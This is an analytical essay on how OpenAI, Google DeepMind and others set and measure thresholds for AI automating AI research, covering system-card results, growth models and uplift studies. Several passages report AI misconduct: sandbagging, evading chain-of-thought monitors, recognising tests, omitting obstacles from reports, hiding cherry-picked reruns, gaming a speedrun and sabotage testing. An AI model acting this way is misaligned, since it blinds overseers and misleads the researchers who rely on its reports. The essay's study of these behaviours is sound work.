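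This would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, but it would also be hard to measure. METR's tests were already near their limit at 16 hours, and two working months are about 340 hours, so someone would have to build much longer tests first. There may also be less time than the critic hopes. The essay allows roughly two years, but at its own figure of one doubling every three and a half months, getting from 16 hours to 340 takes about 15 months. One reader replied that developers should stop now, since each new model makes a later pause harder. Another comment agreed that this would be ideal, but argued that a red line in the future is more politically acceptable.

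### GPT-6 Astra, rated below High

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that other models played a significant role in supervising its training, a first for the company. OpenAI still rated it below High for self-improvement, as it had rated its GPT-5.6 models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests. OpenAI introduced them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, because one older test had become too easy and another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions.

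The test closest to OpenAI's daily work uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Some of the tasks test whether a model can rediscover misaligned behaviour that researchers found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI treats as indicative of High. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it mostly requires searching through large amounts of information and doesn't involve building anything new.

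Two tests concern efficiency. In one, the model writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations, for OpenAI's own hardware, and Astra performed strongly. In the other, the model gets a single chip and tries to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times the original speed. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success at this scale does not show that a model could design and run one of the company's largest training runs.

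In the fourth test, the model has five hours and one chip to improve a raw language model's performance on a benchmark. It scores zero for no improvement and one for matching a version of the raw model that professionals have trained to follow instructions. Another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and a model caught cheating scores zero. The last test has 72 problems, mostly from public machine-learning competitions.

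All five tests measure how well a model does on separate tasks, but the High level concerns its effect on the people who use it, which can differ from its task performance. Fortune reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for mid-August, which, taken at face value, amounts to three assistants for each researcher. The rating makes sense if an agent's workday is worth much less than a mid-career engineer's, and OpenAI compared its system that month to an intern. But none of the five tests measures how much an agent's workday is worth. A more direct test would compare what researchers achieve with the model against what they achieved in 2024.

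The scores also may not reflect Astra's full ability. The model was able to underperform on evaluations without being noticed when OpenAI instructed it to, so a score below the threshold is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. This doesn't mean Astra held back on these tests, and OpenAI reports that it was generally better aligned than its predecessor. In such cases, the framework calls for OpenAI to either draw out the model's real performance or assume a cautious upper bound.

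Outside checks had changed little since the May essay. The security company Irregular tested Astra's cyber capabilities, for example, but the self-improvement chapter contains only OpenAI's own evaluations.

Astra did reach Critical in another category, cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it was the company's first model to do so, able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework prescribes the same halt for Critical cybersecurity as for Critical self-improvement, so the case gives some idea of what a halt might look like. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on August 28, after setting new security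 requirements, and released Astra within a week. The halt was partial and brief, and OpenAI itself decided when the conditions for ending it had been met.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, rated High

Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, met OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement, High, less than eleven weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model meeting the High threshold that OpenAI has deployed externally. This wording leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier.

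OpenAI based the assessment on a set of evaluations specifically for the High level and treated some further tests as informational only. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as an efficient model for everyday work and Astra as the one for the hardest projects, so a gap between them is not surprising. But a model's effect on researchers also depends on how many agents each of them can afford to run, so a cheaper model could help a research team more than its score on a single task suggests.

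| Model | Date of system card or addition | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22, 2026 | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17, 2026 | Critical | Below High |

OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. It has not rated any of its released models Critical for self-improvement.

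The High rating added little to what OpenAI already had to do. It specifically requires only security controls that meet the High standard, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because of its biological and cyber capabilities. Because the model was rated Critical for cybersecurity, it also needed safeguards during development. For the first Astra, these included encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all its tool use, and testing its alignment before staff could use it widely.

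OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to the two new models and tightened its internal security against human misuse and unauthorised behaviour by the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day after the release, says the company's approach is to contain models in isolated environments during research, test and monitor them when staff use them, and guard against misuse and misalignment after release.

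Monitoring is the weakest part of OpenAI's precautions. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which is a serious fault in a research assistant. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the High threshold, but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they were most needed. He grants that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

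## Google DeepMind's research thresholds and those of other companies

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, has one research threshold for how much AI has sped up progress and another for how much of the work AI could do alone. Anthropic, and OpenAI at its Critical level, treat these as alternative ways of reaching a single threshold. Version 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July. In October, the company assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model against a type of threshold that version 3.1 had introduced.

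Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, already included machine-learning research among its four risk areas. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four dangers of automating this research. Malicious actors could build dangerous AI more easily, and untrusted AI systems could subtly subvert the research they help with. A large lead in automation could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power. Progress could also become too fast for the people and institutions that oversee it. The company considers these dangers too abstract and unprecedented to model with numbers, so it set its thresholds by overall judgement.

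### Acceleration and automation

A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. Google gives no number for "substantially" and does not say which years set the historical rate. Anthropic's doubling might qualify, and so might a much smaller speed-up. Because the comparison is with past rates, the level excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown, as Anthropic's latest wording also does. The acceleration must also result from the model's use, so extra chips alone don't count, whereas it is unclear whether they would under OpenAI's lagging indicator.

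A model can reach Google's acceleration level only after it has been in use for a while, because the level covers only acceleration that has already happened. Anthropic can act on a doubling that it expects, and OpenAI can act when it sees a superhuman research agent.

A model reaches the automation level if, at roughly the same total cost, it could take over all the work of "any team" at Google that tries to make AI more capable. The word "any" is ambiguous. If it means every such team, the test is about as demanding as Anthropic's but stricter on cost, because Anthropic also counts models that cost up to five times as much as its staff. If one team is enough, a model that could replace a small group with fairly routine work would qualify, perhaps long before it could run the whole laboratory. Google's reasons for the level fit the first reading better, since they describe an AI that could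 become far more capable in a short time.

For each capability threshold, Google DeepMind recommends how securely developers should protect a model's weights, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, it recommends security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. For the acceleration threshold, it recommends level 3, which may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. For the automation threshold, it recommends level 4, which may also involve isolating the weights and strengthening security at data centres.

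The difference between levels 3 and 4 reflects how much a thief would gain. Stealing a model that speeds up research could help someone develop more powerful models faster. But Google expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's tools and working practices, which a thief with only the weights would lack. A model that can do a whole team's work wouldn't depend on these, so anyone with enough chips could direct it to build something much more powerful, and there might be no effective defence against the result. Google therefore accepts that security at level 4 may slow innovation considerably.

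Google adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 for it to do much good. This is fair, because a thief who can't steal Google's model can steal an equally capable one from a company with weaker defences. But it also weakens the recommendation, since Google does not promise to reach level 4 on its own.

### A safety case for deployment but not for training

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly before each level. When a model passes it, staff assess how close the model is to the level and draw up a response plan. If they think the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

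A model that reaches either research level needs a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the severe risks are now acceptably low. The argument might rest on how well the safeguards work against a model of that ability and on how the model tends to behave. An internal governance body must accept it before Google releases the model externally or deploys it for "high-risk" internal use. Google's examples of such use are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. These reviews had concerned external launches until September 2025, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google was extending them to large internal deployments.

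Google can continue training a model without a safety case after it reaches the automation level, but it needs one before using the model to help develop the next model. OpenAI, by contrast, must halt development when a model reaches its Critical level. Google's rule is sensible if the danger comes from AI systems building their successors, because it requires the check before a model can start doing so. It is less suited to a model that is dangerous in itself, because such a model could do damage during training or testing, before anyone deploys it.

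At the acceleration level, Google requires a safety case for internal uses such as automating research. But a model can reach that level only by speeding up Google's research, so by the time the requirement applies, the risky use has gone on long enough to change the pace of progress. Google could avoid this by acting at the alert threshold, but it promises a full assessment only before a new model's first external release and sets no such deadline for internal use. Some safeguards may apply earlier, under a lower threshold for models able to evade basic oversight.

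Security is the only requirement that also covers further development, and Google can depart from the recommended security levels in two cases. It may decide that its existing protection is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models. If no company reached level 4, Google could therefore go ahead by matching the others. It may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

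An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the April update an improvement but calls its new governance section thin. The section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the committee or official who would accept a safety case. The commentary also objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If a model reaches one of the framework's levels and poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

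### Why Google uses its own progress as evidence

When testing for misuse, a cautious tester assumes that outsiders will get more out of a model than the tester did, because a criminal group might spend months coaxing dangerous abilities out of a model that Google's testers examined for a few weeks. Google DeepMind argues that research ability is different, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. If its own researchers can't speed up their work much with a model, others probably can't either. The company therefore allows itself to use evidence of how much a model speeds up its own research, as well as test results.

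A record of actual progress has an important advantage over benchmark results on separate tasks, because it reflects what happens when an agent has to work with scarce chips, slow human reviewers and an enormous existing codebase.

But Google's progress shows only how much Google has gained from its models. A competitor that had reorganised its research around AI agents might achieve much more with the same models. Models can also improve faster than a large company changes how it works, and the measured acceleration would then lag behind what is already possible. Outsiders can't easily check the figures either, since Google holds the data.

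### How the Gemini models scored

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and found that it had reached neither research level. The assessment relied on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. Google left out two that needed internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others and usually counted the best result, which is reasonable for a system that can try many times and keep its best attempt. Google used the average on one task, because the model couldn't see its own score there and so couldn't have picked its best attempt.

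Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks. One was an experiment on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training, and the other was making a training program run faster. It did about as well as they did on the remaining tasks. Google DeepMind reported that the combined score was substantially below the alert threshold.

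From this, Google concluded that the model could not fully automate a research team's work or yet substantially accelerate AI progress. The first conclusion is sound, because a model that fails at some of a researcher's tasks cannot do all of them. The second is weaker, because a model can save researchers a great deal of time through work that RE-Bench leaves out, such as reviewing code or tracking down bugs in a large system. Google argues that the benchmark covers only a narrow part of research, so a model that does badly even there is unlikely to make much difference overall. That was plausible in 2025, but Google cannot use this argument to judge a model that does well, and by mid-2026 the best models could handle much longer tasks.

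Outside testers examined a related danger, that a model doing AI research could sabotage the research. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models but inconsistent at complicated sabotage with many steps. They thought it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe this way on its own.

If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, its stated rule is to say so and apply safeguards as though the model had. It initially did this in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, out of concern that the model could help with biological and other weapons, but further analysis convinced it that the model fell short. For less capable models, Google sometimes relies on earlier assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro assessment.

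By October 2026, the focus had shifted from benchmark scores to how AI was affecting research inside the company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a broader assessment of research risks. Its main findings were that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly end to end, and that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Both findings suggest that the model was below the two research levels.

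The first finding contrasts with METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Google's researchers may have been getting less help from AI, but the measurements also differ. METR's estimate drew on an index of benchmark scores, which can rise faster for several reasons, including more computing power, while Google looked at the whole research process. Google also hasn't defined "substantially" with a number, so two companies with the same acceleration could correctly report opposite conclusions.

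On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model more capable than Argon, until then Google's most capable, and highlighted the new model's ability to carry out long tasks, one of the abilities that matter most for research. Nearly four weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still had no entry for it. Google's rules require a new full assessment for a new frontier model, but for a later version of an existing model only if the improvement could undermine the earlier conclusion about risk.

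### Companies with other thresholds, or none

As of METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Amazon's research threshold was AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. The threshold didn't cover the period when AI does most but not all of the work. Microsoft included AI research in a broader category, advanced autonomy, which covers the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help.

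Meta's framework at that time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible, and faster research is not itself a catastrophic outcome. This approach keeps attention on actual harm, but it gives no warning that the time to prepare is shrinking. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, addressed loss of control by testing how often its models lie rather than how much research they could do.

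None of the twelve companies in the survey is Chinese. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, proposed a framework for the field that covered the danger of AI research outside human control. They tested a range of models, and none crossed even the lower of their two warning lines for this danger. Their framework does not bind the companies that build China's leading models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. These gaps matter particularly to Google, because it says its security recommendations will work only if all frontier developers follow them.

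Even the three leading companies, which all have research thresholds, differ in what they count as evidence and in what they must then do.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Forward or backward | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the normal rate, partly through automation, or ability to replace all research staff | Both: it can act on an expected doubling | Anthropic, with outside review of some risk reports | Logging, security work and misalignment checks; delay only in two situations |
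| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Forward: tests of what a model can do | OpenAI's management, on advice from its safety leaders | High-standard security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Forward for the agent, backward for the pace | The same | Halt to development until safeguards are in place |
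| Google, acceleration | Substantial speed-up that results from using the model | Backward | An internal governance body | Level 3 security or a substitute; safety case before external or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | Ability to do any capabilities team's work at similar cost | Forward: what a model could do | The same | Level 4 security or a substitute; the same safety case |

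## How far AI research is automated, and whether it speeds itself up

Companies watch for research automation because AI that improves AI could make each improvement come faster than the last. But even if AI systems did all the research, progress might slow down as the easy ideas ran out. A standard equation from growth economics distinguishes these two cases.

### When the loop speeds up

Let A stand for the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Let R stand for research effort. Leaving out a constant,

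growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises with extra effort. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. Economists often put it below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Cotra similarly notes that ten people on an ordinary team don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

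While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire. Once AI does it, R rises with A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A turns the right-hand side into A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the dividing line at 1.

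Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about 3.7, and ten doublings take two and a half years. By then software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and its growth rate has doubled. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls by about 7% with each doubling, but the same thousandfold improvement still takes less than five years.

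Researchers can roughly estimate r from past data because, over a long period of steady growth, software doubles r times for every doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed such evidence for the research organisation Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (an r above 1) and significantly accelerate progress even without more chips.

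If r is above 1, how far the acceleration would go also depends on the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and on how far software is from its efficiency limits. Davidson and Houlden include both factors in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They guess that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The first outcome would exceed Anthropic's doubling, and the second would be at least twice OpenAI's fivefold pace.

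The simple equation also assumes that AI can already do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and separates two effects of better software, which makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, that share limits how fast research can go, however cheap AI labour becomes, and halving the share doubles the maximum speed.

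### Whether a shortage of chips blocks the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could weaken the self-improvement loop, including shortages of data, computing power for training, and human labour for the parts of research that agents can't do. The sharpest dispute is over the computing power researchers need for experiments to test their ideas.

How much automating AI research would speed it up depends on how well researchers' labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is close to zero, a company with a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more chips would hardly go faster, because the researchers would be waiting for experiments to run. If σ is well above 1, they could largely make up for the shortage, for example by choosing their experiments better.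 Cotra's square-root rule, in which labour and chips matter equally, has a σ of exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for leading AI companies using two models, with opposite results. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. In their second model, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the largest AI systems, σ was about zero. They caution that they had little data on the companies' computing power and wages.

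If Cotra's rule holds and a company gets no more chips, AI labour still rises with A, but research effort rises only with the square root of A. In the growth equation, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/2 − β). With the earlier values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, it falls by about 13% each time A doubles, instead of rising by 7% as before. Growth would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as A rises, the same chips can run more experiments, so research effort is again proportional to A and the 7% rise returns.

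The main question is how large an experiment has to be. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, researchers can use fewer chips by testing it on the small one, and they will need fewer still as algorithms improve. But if they must test ideas at close to the size of the next model, they will use the chips freed by better algorithms to run larger test models, and a company with enough chips for ten such experiments will still be able to run only ten. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure σ directly.

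### What agents can do alone

AI companies report that their models already do a large part of AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and it post-trained a smaller model from a rather vague instruction. Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those decisions may matter more than all the rest, and independent experiments suggest that AI is still bad at them.

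*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery that people had recently made. The test was based on a paper that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen, about a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. It had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

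Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. Sol's share drops to 15% when the two methods are compared at similar training times and improvements that broke the spirit of the task are excluded, and Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

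The models' write-ups were misleading. When the models could not make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so picking the best of many runs can make a useless method look effective. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out entirely. A person would have had to check everything, which would have removed much of the time saved.

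The models had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the same approach but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper.

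InnovationEval does set a high bar, because the human technique was a published success and most ideas that researchers spend 3,000 hours of chip time on probably turn out worse. A model that could reliably match that technique would be better than many professional researchers. Owen and Bye also think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a single target score. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. A second model with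 different supporting software failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample. Authors who have spent months on one approach may also undervalue another, but they are best placed to notice when a plausible paper does not answer its question.

Agents do much better when success is easy to check. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image-recognition program to 94% accuracy on one chip as quickly as possible. Fable 5 set a new record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It predicted that they would reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take people hours or days.

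### How much faster people work with AI

People still direct AI research, so for now how fast they work with AI matters more than what agents achieve alone. In the best-known experiment, run between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

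That result is out of date, and a follow-up found the experiment hard to repeat. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers from August 2025, ten of them from the first trial, for more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept certain tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made these problems worse. People who ran several agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

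METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried to avoid this problem at the end of November. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could hold back tasks because everyone was given the same one, making a training script run faster. METR randomly gave some participants the newer Fable 5 and others Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. However, the design cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and speeding up a script is the kind of easily checked work that models do best.

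Records of ordinary work are easier to collect than trial data. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. These figures can overstate the benefit, because people with agents take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, some of which may have little value.

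### From lines of code to research progress

Coding is only part of research, so a company that writes eight times as much code doesn't make discoveries eight times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how Anthropic's eightfold increase in code might affect research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest economic model their total output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level, the square root of eight.

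This figure depends little on whether extra code can replace other work. If it can't, researchers will move their time from coding to whatever is slowing them down. An eightfold increase in code then implies that AI made each hour of coding perhaps 23 times as productive, which would free much of their time for other work. If extra code can replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and AI would only need to make each hour about four times as productive to explain the eightfold increase. Kwa estimates the figure at 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

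The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. If Anthropic's code has become similarly wordy, Kwa's estimate drops to about two. People also use AI to write things they hardly need, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. Some people also code more than they should because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but colleagues at METR disagree.

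AI research depends on computing power as well as labour, so it speeds up by less than the increase in researchers' output. Kwa estimates the effect with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. He calculates that 2.8 times the output per researcher makes research about 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher.

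Cotra's figure for the labour needed to reach Anthropic's threshold was about ten, mainly because she distinguishes faster research from faster overall progress. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, chips and algorithms each contribute a factor of three. If eight times as much code makes algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast, and the supply of chips grows as usual, overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast.

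Asking staff directly avoids these steps, but their answers are hard to believe. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff typically reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this figure were accurate, forecasts of AI timelines should be much shorter, and asks Anthropic's leaders to say what they themselves believe. METR criticised the company's February survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

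Forecasters therefore have to reconcile very different estimates of how much AI speeds up work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that its member Daniel Kokotajlo weighed METR's follow-up trial (1.04x to 1.2x), Anthropic's survey (4x) and a private estimate by Greenblatt for research labour as a whole (1.7x). His best guess for coding was 2x.

### How much of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI

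METR's study of Anthropic started with the improvement in the company's models and worked back to its causes. About two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR was not paid for the work, though Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that AI companies give it free use of their models.

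Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR applies its headline figure of about two only to well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks on which agents look strongest.

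METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Sudden progress does not by itself show that AI is responsible. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic credited human research and said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It gave outside reviewers more detail but said it could not substantiate the explanation publicly. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic later removed from the public assessment had several plausible interpretations.

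In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This fits a simple calculation in which AI contributes 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. For overall speedups of 1.3 and 3, which METR said would not surprise it, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4. The low figure would be a modest effect, while at the high one AI's contribution alone would exceed Anthropic's threshold.

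The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. They now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. One of their methods gives 2027 even though it assumes the recent pace won't accelerate. Extrapolating from staff reports of speed-ups gives mid-2028 instead.

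These forecasts are only as reliable as METR's estimate of AI's contribution, which is also relevant to the dispute over chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, extra labour without extra chips achieves almost nothing. If AI labour has caused most of a doubling, chips were not yet that strict a limit at Anthropic. They could become one later, as the company runs out of improvements that need few experiments.

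### Models that could hold back

Tests of research ability are reliable only if the model is trying. GPT-6 Astra could underperform without being noticed when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also found, largely in tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their chain of thought. In OpenAI's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

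Instructing a model to underperform is artificial, but a model could also have its own reasons to underperform. For example, a model with doubts about automated research might deliberately do badly on a test of whether it is dangerously good at such research, and its low score would reassure the company. Transformer reports that Astra recognises tests so often that the evaluators at Apollo Research thought their own results had lost much of their value.

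A company could look for such behaviour by giving a model the same coding tasks twice, described once as safety research and once as research to make AI more capable. If the scores differed consistently, the model's effort would seem to depend on what it thought the work was for. The comparison would not detect a model that held back equally in both cases.

A lower score on the safety version would also undermine the hope that automated safety research will keep up with AI capabilities. If agents did safety work less well than other research and hid the shortfall, faster research would widen the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it, even though the company's records would list plenty of safety work.

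### Better indicators

Benchmarks need a better human comparison. METR (2026) points out that most tests of whether agents can improve training methods have no human score, or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of work. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", which expresses agents' research ability as an amount of money. In early trials on NanoGPT, a small language model, METR spent more than $10,000 on agents and estimated a horizon of between $0 and $3,000.

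To study people who work with AI, METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials that fewer participants would refuse, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. The second design removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but people who dislike working without AI may still decline to take part. Kwa wants companies to measure how much useful code they produce, rather than how many lines, and how their researchers now divide their time. If researchers still spend about half their time coding, the simple square-root estimate is probably close to correct. Redwood Research proposes that an outside organisation interview the companies' staff.

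None of these is a measurement of r. To measure it, researchers would need to know how AI's contribution to the pace of progress changes as AI improves, and to separate that contribution from the effect of more chips. Lifland and colleagues took a first step by fitting one version of their model to a speed-up from AI of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. Even such a steep rise would not show that r is above 1, because each task AI takes over from people speeds up research, and the pace can climb for a while even if r is below 1. This effect ends when no tasks are left to automate. If progress then kept accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, r would have to be above 1, but by that point AI would already be doing all of the research.

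## Takeover by very many copies of one system

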